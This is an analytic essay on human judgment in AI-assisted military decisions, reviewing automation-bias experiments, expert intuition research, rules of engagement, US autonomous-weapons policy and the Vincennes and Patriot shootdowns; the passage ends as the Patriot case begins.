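Psychologists call it automation bias when a commander defers to software even though she had the time and evidence to catch an error but did not use them. If she has nine minutes for a check that takes seven, but approves the software's recommendation after 20 seconds, a lack of time doesn't explain her approval. If she has only four minutes, her deference is forced. It can also be reasonable if the software is accurate enough for what is at stake.

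When time is short, people may agree with a machine more often because doing so is sensible, or because a countdown makes them rush a check they had time to finish. An experiment therefore has to show more than a rise in agreement. Measuring how much of the available time people used can help distinguish the two explanations.

### Experiments with a clock

In the larger of Swaroop and colleagues' two experiments, 316 people recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, but they could exceed it, and everyone had the same 20 minutes in total.

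When the advice appeared alongside the puzzle, people with a countdown gave the same answer as the AI in 59% of the cases where the AI was wrong or second-best, compared with 41% for people without a countdown. Some of them may have reached the same bad answer by themselves, but that would not explain the difference. This is the largest effect of time pressure in these experiments, and running out of time does not seem to explain it. People with the 60-second countdown took 41 seconds on average, while those without it took 76. The countdown group also scored only slightly lower, at 0.74 against 0.77.

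The effect was weaker in the smaller experiment, which had 159 participants. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown. Agreement with bad advice rose only from 51% without the countdown to 56% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had worked under the countdown kept hurrying after it was gone, so the blocks without it were no longer a reliable baseline.

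Professionals may behave differently from people recruited online. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum that a common DNA test requires.

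Wrong advice replaced a correct answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) each. The 280 estimates in each condition include cases in which the AI was right, so experts who received wrong advice gave in to it more than 7% of the time. Some of the changes may also have been ordinary inconsistency, which could not be measured because nobody repeated the task without the AI.

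When wrong advice replaced a correct answer, however, the experts' average error rose from 19.4 percentage points without the countdown to 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts relied more heavily on the AI when rushed. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, average reliance across all images rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

That rise is statistically significant but small. If an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, a reliance of 0.48 would move the expert's answer to 29.6%, and a reliance of 0.54 would move it to 30.8%. Both answers are above the 25% line, which helps explain why pressure could increase reliance without producing more wrong answers.

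Greater reliance on the AI does not explain an increase of more than eight points in the error. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports reliance for only the cases where wrong advice swayed the expert. In those cases it rose from 0.58 to 0.65. A rise of 0.07 can move an estimate by at most seven points, even if the expert and the AI start 100 points apart. With only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, much of the difference could be due to chance.

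The AI also helped these experts overall. Under the countdown, their average error was 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 without it. Experts working alone with no countdown had an average error of 13.6 points, so on this task hurried experts with the AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it.

In the luggage-screening experiments, people relied on the machine too little. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of bags. Some worked alone, and others had either a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, people did worse with less time, with or without an aid, but when it came afterward, less time hurt only those working alone. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly performed worse than the aid would have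 alone, and time pressure did not correct this.

Time pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task that people get right only about 55% of the time. The workers gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was wrong about half the reviews. For some reviews, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

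Accuracy fell under the time limit, although people took only about 20 seconds on average. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." The group results are less clear. Among workers who also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, those under time pressure gave up more correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they also accepted fewer corrections when it was right. If they had simply deferred more, they would have accepted the AI's verdict more often in both cases. In Haduong and Smith's statistical models, the type of pressure predicted accuracy but did not predict either measure of reliance.

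When workers had no time limit but stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, though their accuracy hardly changed. Haduong and Smith did not test high stakes and a deadline together, and a commander in battle may face both.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how reliable the machines were. In an experiment described in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in a simulated drone mission depended on the aid more when they had less time, and this improved their results when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports a similar finding from 2009 by Rice and Keller. People with plenty of time tended to ignore an excellent aid and did worse than it would have done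 alone, while people under pressure followed it and did as well or better. With an AI that is wrong half the time, as in the hotel experiment, the same increase in deference would not raise accuracy.

The timing of the advice also matters, because hurried people seem to stay close to whichever answer came first, their own or the machine's. When Swaroop and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation only after people had answered, people agreed with bad advice 44% of the time with the countdown and 36% without it, a smaller difference than when the advice came first. They also describe work by Cao and colleagues, in which giving people less time to reconsider their answer after seeing the AI's advice usually made them rely on the advice less, presumably because they kept the answer they already had.

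This pattern also fits Rieger and Manzey's finding that late advice protected people from the effects of a shorter inspection. It fits the hotel experiment less well, since those workers answered first and still abandoned more correct answers when rushed. Their answers were only slightly better than guesses, so they may have had little confidence in them.

In the puzzle experiment, asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice raised the average time under pressure from 41 seconds to 55. An officer with four minutes may not want to spend a third more time on each proposal. But the extra time helped the people most inclined to copy the AI. On hard puzzles under pressure, they scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came second.

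### Cadets and crews

Few experiments on machine advice have used military participants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

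These figures show that trained users can be less prone to automation bias, but they provide little evidence about time pressure. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds, and the researchers varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft was hidden. The figures also don't prove that military training made the difference. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but people choose to attend West Point, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public did.

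The cadets did seem to respond to evidence of quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, and it takes no time in battle because the testing is done beforehand.

Military crews under time pressure can also reject a machine's output even when it is correct. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment.

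Kahn and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from obedience. If a headquarters orders its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the errors come from the order. They think this is closer to what happened with Israel's Lavender system, and that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

### What the extra time is for

More time improves the officer's decision only if she can use it to learn something that doesn't come from the machine. Suppose 90 of every 100 proposals are right, and a drone crew correctly identifies 90% of launchers and 90% of decoys. If she rejects every proposal the crew disputes, she stops nine of the ten wrong strikes, but also nine of the 90 right ones.

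Suppose she spends the same seven minutes rereading the software's explanation, which looks equally convincing for launchers and decoys, so she can only approve all 100 proposals or reject some at random. If she rejects ten at random, she will on average stop one wrong strike and nine correct ones. Rereading for an hour would not improve her decisions. A confidence score that was lower for decoys would help her, but she could read it in a few seconds.

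The experiments include both advice that people could check and advice that they could not. Some of Haduong and Smith's participants saw explanations that ChatGPT had written to justify the AI's verdict. ChatGPT could justify either verdict on the same review, so studying the explanation for longer would not have helped people much in judging which verdict was right. In the alien puzzles, the explanation named an intermediate symptom that people could check against the rules on the screen. In the harder aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice however long they looked. Kahn and colleagues therefore left those rounds out when they measured automation bias.

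Prior knowledge can also serve as independent information. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time moved away from the AI's recommendation and closer to their own knowledge. Rosbach and colleagues add that, in the same research, people with task-relevant knowledge were better at this.

If the officer has no source independent of the machine, she cannot review its proposals however much time she has, and slowing the fighting down would not help her. Likewise, a longer look at Maven's proposal to strike the Minab site would not have brought up the analyst's note about changes there, which was stored in a separate system.

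### From seconds to staff work

In most of these experiments, one person had a few seconds or a minute to answer a question with a known answer. Generals and their staffs work together for hours or days on questions that often have no single right answer. Two experiments come closer to staff work, although neither measured whether people accepted bad plans.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions, with tighter time requirements towards the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but their overall strategies did not change significantly. A staff could likewise ask its software for more calculations and still decide for itself what to do with them.

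Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many steps each person would have needed without AI, then calculated the share that the tools had saved:

offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) ÷ steps without AI

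Someone who did in 11 steps what would otherwise have taken 20 would score 0.45, the share of steps saved. The average score was 0.451 with a one-hour limit and 0.308 with a four-hour limit, so people under more time pressure gave the tools more of the work. People with higher scores also tended to understand the finished code less well, though some people used the AI to learn and understood their code well.

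This result is the best sign in these experiments that time pressure lasting hours, not seconds, can increase reliance. But the researchers assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used the result to show that their new measure worked, so the experiment is weak evidence for the assumption. Two better-known measures, the share of AI-written code that people kept and the mental effort they reported, did not differ significantly between the groups. Saving steps also doesn't necessarily mean accepting errors, since a programmer may hand over routine work and still check it carefully.

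A general's experience might make her less likely to defer to a machine. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, pathologists with over 15 years' experience relied on the AI about 0.18 less than those with under five, three times the effect of the countdown. Only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience, though, so this estimate is rough. A general is also further from the raw evidence than a pathologist looking at a slide. Even if she knows a great deal about war, she may have only a summary that software helped to write.

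A commander's staff could make her more or less likely to defer to a machine. Ten officers can check ten parts of a plan at once, but each may assume that someone else has checked the doubtful part. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams to find out how military procedures affect trust in AI, as well as studies of older officers and other ranks. Such experiments would also need to let participants delay a decision. Participants shown a hotel review or an aircraft had to give an answer, but a commander can often keep her existing plan until her staff has checked the new one.

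## Whether fast expert judgment is still judgment

Experienced people often decide in seconds and have good grounds for what they do. This counts against Premise 4, under which a decision made in seconds is not a decision at all. Psychologists in the field of naturalistic decision making study such people at work to find out how they do it.

### Twenty-six fire commanders

The best-known study of fast expert judgment is *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a report for the US Army based on interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through the account looking for decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else, and found 156 in 32 incidents.

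The fire commanders handled 127 of the 156 decisions (81%) by recognising a familiar kind of situation and doing what usually works in it. They compared options in only 18 cases (under 12%), and in the other 11 they had to invent a response. The researchers had expected them to compare two options at a time, since there is no time to compare more during a fire. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

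Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. Commanders recognise the situation as typical. This tells them what is probably causing the trouble, what should happen next and which actions usually work, with the most typical action first.
2. They take the first action on that list.
3. If they have time, they run it through in their minds to see whether it would work here.
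4. They order it if it would work, adjust it if it nearly would, and otherwise reject it and try the next one.

One commander went through these steps several times in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front. He pictured his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger all of them. He rejected a second device for the same reason, then looked for another way to use it but found none simple enough. Finally, he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind.

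He never compared two options side by side, but he had a reason for each rejection. If software had proposed the standard harness, he could have rejected it in the same few seconds. A machine's proposal can replace the first action on a commander's list, and she can still test it in her mind.

His choice was also flawed. The belt was sized for a firefighter in a heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope. Taking the first option that seems workable saves time, but the person deciding may never think of a better one.

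Commanders also use recognition to notice when something is wrong. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. He noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water no longer matched an ordinary house fire.

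### What the interviews leave out

All of this depends on what the officers remembered. About a third of the incidents were at least three years old, and an officer who had weighed two options for a couple of seconds might well have forgotten doing so. Some of the decision points came partly from the interviewers. When an officer could not think of any other options, they suggested ones that a novice might have tried. The researchers also inferred much of the coding, and they did not formally test whether different coders would agree.

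Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge whether the commanders' decisions were correct, and they present the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. The interviews are good evidence that experienced commanders can act quickly without feeling that they are choosing between options. They are weaker evidence about what happens in the commanders' minds, and weaker still about how often fast decisions are right.

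The decision times also leave out the time that commanders spent sizing up the scene. This matters a great deal for the officer in the air operations centre, whose check on the missile launcher takes seven minutes. Suppose a drone needs five of those minutes to get into position. Experience may help her recognise the vehicle within seconds of seeing it, but it doesn't shorten the drone's flight, so she still can't check the proposal if she has only four minutes. But if live video of the vehicle is already on her screen, an expert's review might take 20 seconds. Expertise shortens review time most when independent information is already available.

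Experts also need a familiar situation to recognise. One fire in the study broke out at an oil pumping station when a huge tank ruptured, sending up flames more than 50 feet high. The fire chiefs from the surrounding small towns had never seen anything like it. After two days of confusion, they spent the third day just planning. They needed a week to contain the fire, largely with the help of consultants who had dealt with such fires before. Recognition accounted for 10 of the 22 decisions there (45%), compared with 117 of 134 (87%) in the other incidents. Commanders facing a new kind of attack could be in the same position, and they may not have a day to plan.

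### Naval officers under stress

Aegis cruisers are US Navy warships that combine powerful radar with air-defence missiles. Officers direct the ship's air defence from a room called the combat information center. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) set out to identify the decisions these officers make and the cues and strategies they use. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues later published a journal article, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996).

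The 1993 results resemble those from the fires. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that 87% of the officers' exchanges of information about what was happening involved matching events to something they had met before, and another 12% involved building a story to explain the events. When the officers chose what to do, they recognised a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement 94% of the time. Some of their speed therefore came from other people, who had worked out the responses before the ship sailed.

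The Vincennes shootdown led the Navy to study such decisions more closely. On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.

The crew also had reason to fear waiting too long, because two anti-ship missiles had nearly sunk another American warship, the USS Stark, in 1987. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) discusses that attack together with the shootdown.

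The Vincennes case is a problem for both sides of the argument about fast judgment. If Kahn and colleagues are right that the ship's system had correctly identified the airliner, then the crew rejected a machine's output with very little time to decide, which should be impossible under premise 4. But the crew's own judgment was wrong, and accepting the output would have saved 290 lives.

After the shootdown, the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the programme's first results, from ten teams in a simulated Aegis combat center. The scenarios, set in the Persian Gulf, involved aircraft that approached with unclear intentions and ignored warnings. Observers counted 148 errors. In 33 of them the team lost track of the overall situation, and in another 21 someone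 failed to act on a message from within the team. Some of the errors probably came from unfamiliar laboratory equipment.

Only one team turned its ship to see whether the aircraft would change course to follow, though the other teams had the same chance before deciding. This manoeuvre can quickly provide independent evidence, because a pilot who keeps adjusting course towards a moving ship is probably not just passing by.

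In further tests, experienced officers made mistakes like those on the Vincennes. Morrison and colleagues report that the officers confused one aircraft's identification number with another's, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first assessment of a threat when new information contradicted it. An expert who recognises the wrong pattern may then interpret everything else to fit it.

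Klein and colleagues had already predicted that software offering options would go unused or worsen performance under time pressure, and that software giving a clearer picture of the situation would improve it. The Navy's researchers built a prototype of the second kind. It showed how an aircraft's height and distance had changed over time, so officers did not have to remember whether it was climbing. It also listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and what an officer would have to assume to accept it.

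Eight expert teams each worked through two scenarios with the prototype and two without it. Teams using it identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the danger may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they issued no more warnings than they did without it. The designers tested their own product on a small number of teams and couldn't tell which parts of the display had helped. Still, the experiment is evidence that software can support fast human judgment without recommending what to do.

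### When intuition deserves trust

Neither the fire commanders' successes nor the Vincennes shows how far to trust fast judgment in general. Klein took up this question with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuition. They expected to disagree, but their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they agreed on most of it.

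Kahneman's doubts began in the Israeli army in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching field tests and interviewing each candidate, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about the next candidate, an experience he called the illusion of validity.

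He was also influenced by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 comparisons between expert forecasts and simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the experts had. One reason is that people are inconsistent. In a later study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rule every time.

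Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition is trustworthy when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that what a person notices predicts what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback on errors to learn those regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions when they spot an infection before the blood test shows it, since they see many babies and soon learn from the test whether they were right.

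Naval air defence lacks some of the regularity and feedback that officers need to develop reliable fast judgment. A missile obeys physical laws, but a pilot's intentions are harder to read. Hutchins and Kowalski note that many real encounters end with the aircraft simply flying away. An officer who suspected an attack then never learns whether the pilot was planning one, changed his mind or was lost. After 50 such encounters, she could be more confident but no better at judging pilots' intentions.

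### A commander who sees a summary

A commander who follows the battle through a machine's summary faces further problems with both conditions. What she sees depends on the software as well as the enemy, so a change in either can make her experience outdated. Suppose that in March nine out of ten vehicles labelled "high confidence" really are launchers. In April the supplier retrains the software, and the figure falls to seven. Her screen looks the same, but the instinct she built up in March now misleads her. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, so this could happen often.

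Her feedback may also come from the software. Suppose 20 of the 100 vehicles she destroys are decoys, and the software that mistook them for launchers also assesses the strikes. It records 100 launchers destroyed, so she has no reason to doubt her judgment. If a separate team examined 20 of the wrecks at random, it would find about four decoys. That would give her the feedback she needs, as long as the team can reach the wrecks or get good pictures of them.

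A summary may also leave out a detail an expert would have noticed. The officer in the burning house left because it was hot and quiet. A summary on a screen that said his crew had found the fire and was spraying it would have matched what he believed until then, and nobody would have thought to mention how quiet it was. The Navy's prototype was safer in this respect because it showed the aircraft's track and the evidence against the current assessment.

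Officers may still develop useful intuition about the software itself. Wood and Rebera argue that people with good judgment and a basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without understanding its inner workings. An officer might learn, for example, that the software often mistakes farm trucks for launchers at dusk. But as with any other skill, she has to find out when the software was wrong, and it has to stay the same long enough for her to learn how it behaves.

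Engagement decisions can also meet the conditions more easily than command decisions. An officer who reviews images for launchers can practise on thousands of images with known answers. A general may choose the main effort of a campaign only a few times in her career, and its success depends on much besides her choice, so her intuition about it deserves less trust. But she usually has hours or days to deliberate and ask other people.

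### Will machines surpass intuition or wear it away?

Some writers think commanders' intuition will soon matter much less. Gerras and Hill, in *Meat versus Machines*, call it dangerous to assume that this intuition is superior, and want research to proceed as though people had no built-in advantage. Citing Kahneman's conditions for reliable intuition, they point out that war is seldom predictable, that its feedback is slow and confused, and that commanders may not survive bad mistakes to learn from them, as software can.

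Gerras and Hill are right that an officer's rank and years of service don't show that her intuition is good. But if nobody finds out whether the aircraft meant to attack, software has no correct answer to learn from either. It can practise millions of times in a simulation, but Gerras and Hill themselves say that training is not war. Meehl's formulas predicted things like academic success, and students don't change their behaviour to defeat a formula the way an enemy would. Gerras and Hill do not report a trial of AI against experienced commanders, and they allow that expert intuition may still prove to be a human advantage.

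Wood and Rebera are more confident that it will. They argue that good judgment can't be reduced to rules, and that if it could, engineers would probably have written it into the software already. This is a weak argument against machine learning, which finds patterns without anyone writing rules. Their example is more persuasive. A system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person watching the video sees that he has no weapon. That person can catch the error whether or not a future machine could too.

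Others worry that commanders will lose their intuition. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, start from what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. They argue that commanders develop it by repeatedly making independent decisions, so those who get used to accepting a machine's answers will stop developing it. They want military academies to make officers explain their reasoning, challenge one another's conclusions and practise working without the software.

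The mechanism is plausible and fits the research on expertise, but the case for it rests mainly on Clausewitz's account of how judgment forms and on research into automation bias. One finding cited in support is that people accept 60 to 80% of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong, which is far higher than the rates among the West Point cadets. Showing erosion would require following the same officers over several years and periodically testing them without the machine.

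How a headquarters divides work between software and officers could speed up any loss of skill. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, observe that expertise often shows only in rare cases at the edge of a field, because many trained people can handle the routine ones. Software is likely to take over the routine cases first and pass the unusual ones to people. Officers would then face the cases that demand the most experience without the routine work that used to provide it.

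A decline in officers' skill could also decide the dispute for the wrong reason. Suppose practised officers identify launchers correctly 90% of the time and the software 85%. If officers who have spent three years approving its proposals fall to 80%, the software will outperform them without having improved. A headquarters could guard against this by having officers judge one case in ten before they see the software's answer, then checking independently who was right. The officers would get practice and feedback, and the headquarters would learn whether the software was improving or its officers were getting worse.

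## Rules of engagement and standing orders as decisions made in advance

Someone who has no time to judge once the shooting starts may have judged beforehand. Naval officers do this when they choose a tactic that fits rules of engagement written before the ship sailed. If advance judgment can govern a machine in the same way, the fourth premise is much weaker, because the machine is carrying out a decision the commander has already made.

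Armies have faced a similar problem before. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how, to 19th-century Prussia. Armies had become too fast and too spread out for generals to direct a battle from the centre, so generals stated their intent in advance and left the details to officers on the spot. Those officers could notice when an order no longer made sense, which a machine may be unable to do.

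### How an order binds a machine

Rules of engagement usually let forces fire in self-defence against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Sensors can't measure intent, so someone has to choose signs of it that they can measure, such as speed, height, course and whether an aircraft answers the coded radio query that identifies friends. Much of the judgment lies in choosing those signs. A rule based on course and radio silence, for example, treats a pilot who is attacking a ship the same as one who is flying straight at it with a broken radio and can't answer its warnings.

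Air defence forces also use three standard weapon control orders:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

The choice between weapons free and weapons tight decides whether an unidentified aircraft may be fired on. A commander with 30 of her own aircraft in the area would probably choose tight, while one who has kept hers away could choose free. Software can apply either order, but only to the labels it has assigned. If it labels a friendly jet as an enemy missile, weapons tight does not protect the pilot.

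Crews on Aegis warships write engagement decisions into the combat system in advance. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes "doctrine statements", if-then rules that determine how the ship's computer treats objects with particular features. The crew also chooses how much the system does on its own. In its most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that matches the relevant statements unless someone stops it.

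Commanders can constrain a weapon that searches for its own targets by limiting where and when it searches. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars by itself. The people who launch it choose the place and time of the search but not the specific radar, so they are judging that any radar transmitting there during the search is an acceptable target.

Delegated authority determines who may make these choices. A fleet commander can allow each captain to switch on automatic fire, or require captains to ask her first. She can enforce her decision through the software by controlling whose login unlocks the automatic mode.

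Commander's intent is much broader. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which defines it as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". A captain can apply an intent such as "Keep the tankers afloat until Sunday", but a missile-defence computer can't. Planning software might be able to, though it would have to work out what the commander meant.

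### The American directive and its revision

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, but not that a person approve every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the quoted phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

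The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only a target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank.

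Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

The directive exempts some defensive systems from this senior review. To qualify, a system must defend crewed vehicles, ships or occupied bases against attacks that are "time-critical" or too numerous to handle individually, fire only at materiel (equipment, not people), and have an operator who can intervene. The Pentagon therefore accepts the first premise for these missions and relies on advance limits and a person who can stop the system. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or systems that aren't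 weapons, so it generally leaves out decision aids like the one on the air operations officer's screen.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

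The policy could also change without a public announcement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of the joint targeting manual that the military approved in April 2026 without disclosing it. A new chapter describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The public can still read only the 2018 edition. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which may be true of current practice even if the manual describes a different future.

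### A firing rule for one ship

The officer defending a ship against a missile flying at 800 metres per second had 16 seconds to decide, too little for a useful check. Her captain, however, has known since Monday that the ship will come within range of the missile batteries on Thursday. On Tuesday he writes a rule. From 6 a.m. on Thursday to 6 a.m. on Friday, within a marked stretch of sea, the ship may fire without further approval at any object that:

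- flies below 50 metres
- moves faster than 600 metres per second
- is on course to pass within a kilometre of the ship
- does not answer as friendly

After 12 interceptors, the crew must ask him to renew the permission.

| Part of the rule | What the captain judges on Tuesday | What he leaves to sensors and software |
|---|---|---|
| Height and speed | Crewed aircraft do not fly this fast this low, so a match is almost certainly a missile | Measuring height and speed |
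| Course | A missile that will pass wide is not worth an interceptor | Predicting the path |
| No friendly reply | Silence is enough, given the other conditions | Sending the query and detecting an answer |
| Area and hours | The danger there justifies automatic fire | Tracking position and time |
| 12 interceptors | How much of the stock this passage may use up | Counting launches |

This rule does not cover the slower missile, which flies at 270 metres per second. The officer has 78 seconds to decide about one, but the captain worries that several will arrive together, so he lowers the speed threshold to 250 metres per second.

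The rule now covers some crewed aircraft too. Suppose a friendly jet is flying home low over the water at 260 metres per second. Battle damage has knocked out its transponder, the device that answers the friendly query, and the pilot heads for the convoy because it is the nearest help. The sensors measure everything correctly, the jet meets every condition in the rule, and the ship fires. The captain would never have ordered that shot, and he could have prevented it on Tuesday by requiring the officer's approval for anything slower than 600 metres per second, or by excluding a corridor for returning aircraft.

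### When the judgment is still the captain's

A captain can be legally responsible for a shot without exercising any judgment about it. For the shot to count as his own decision, the rule behind it should meet four conditions.

A standing order expresses a commander's judgment only if the situation it covers was foreseeable, because he can't weigh a danger he had no way of imagining. Its limits also have to be narrow enough that he would give the same answer in nearly every case they cover. His staff can check this by running the rule on a month of recorded radar tracks and showing him everything the ship would have fired at. If he objects to some of those shots, the rule doesn't yet express his judgment.

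The authority has to expire, partly because small risks add up. If the chance that a friendly aircraft meets the rule on a given day is *p*, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one such case in *n* days is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in 1,000, the captain accepts a 0.1% risk for his one day on the hostile coast. If nobody turns the setting off for 180 days, the risk reaches about 16%, although he never decided that the rule was worth that much risk.

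Information goes out of date even faster. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If they can drive at 30 km/h, they could be anywhere within about 20 square kilometres after five minutes and about 314 after 20 minutes. The commander approved a strike on one formation in one place. A swarm that searches 314 square kilometres for individual tanks is no longer carrying out that decision, and it may find vehicles that were never part of the formation.

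Finally, someone has to be able to withdraw the authority. That person needs to learn that the situation has changed, and needs a working link to the weapon and enough time to use it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the target groups, but the drones could continue after losing the radio signal. Once a link fails, only the limits already programmed into the weapon can stop it. A weapon that is likely to lose contact therefore needs an earlier expiry time.

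### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army, examined the shootdowns in his 2017 paper *Patriot Wars*.

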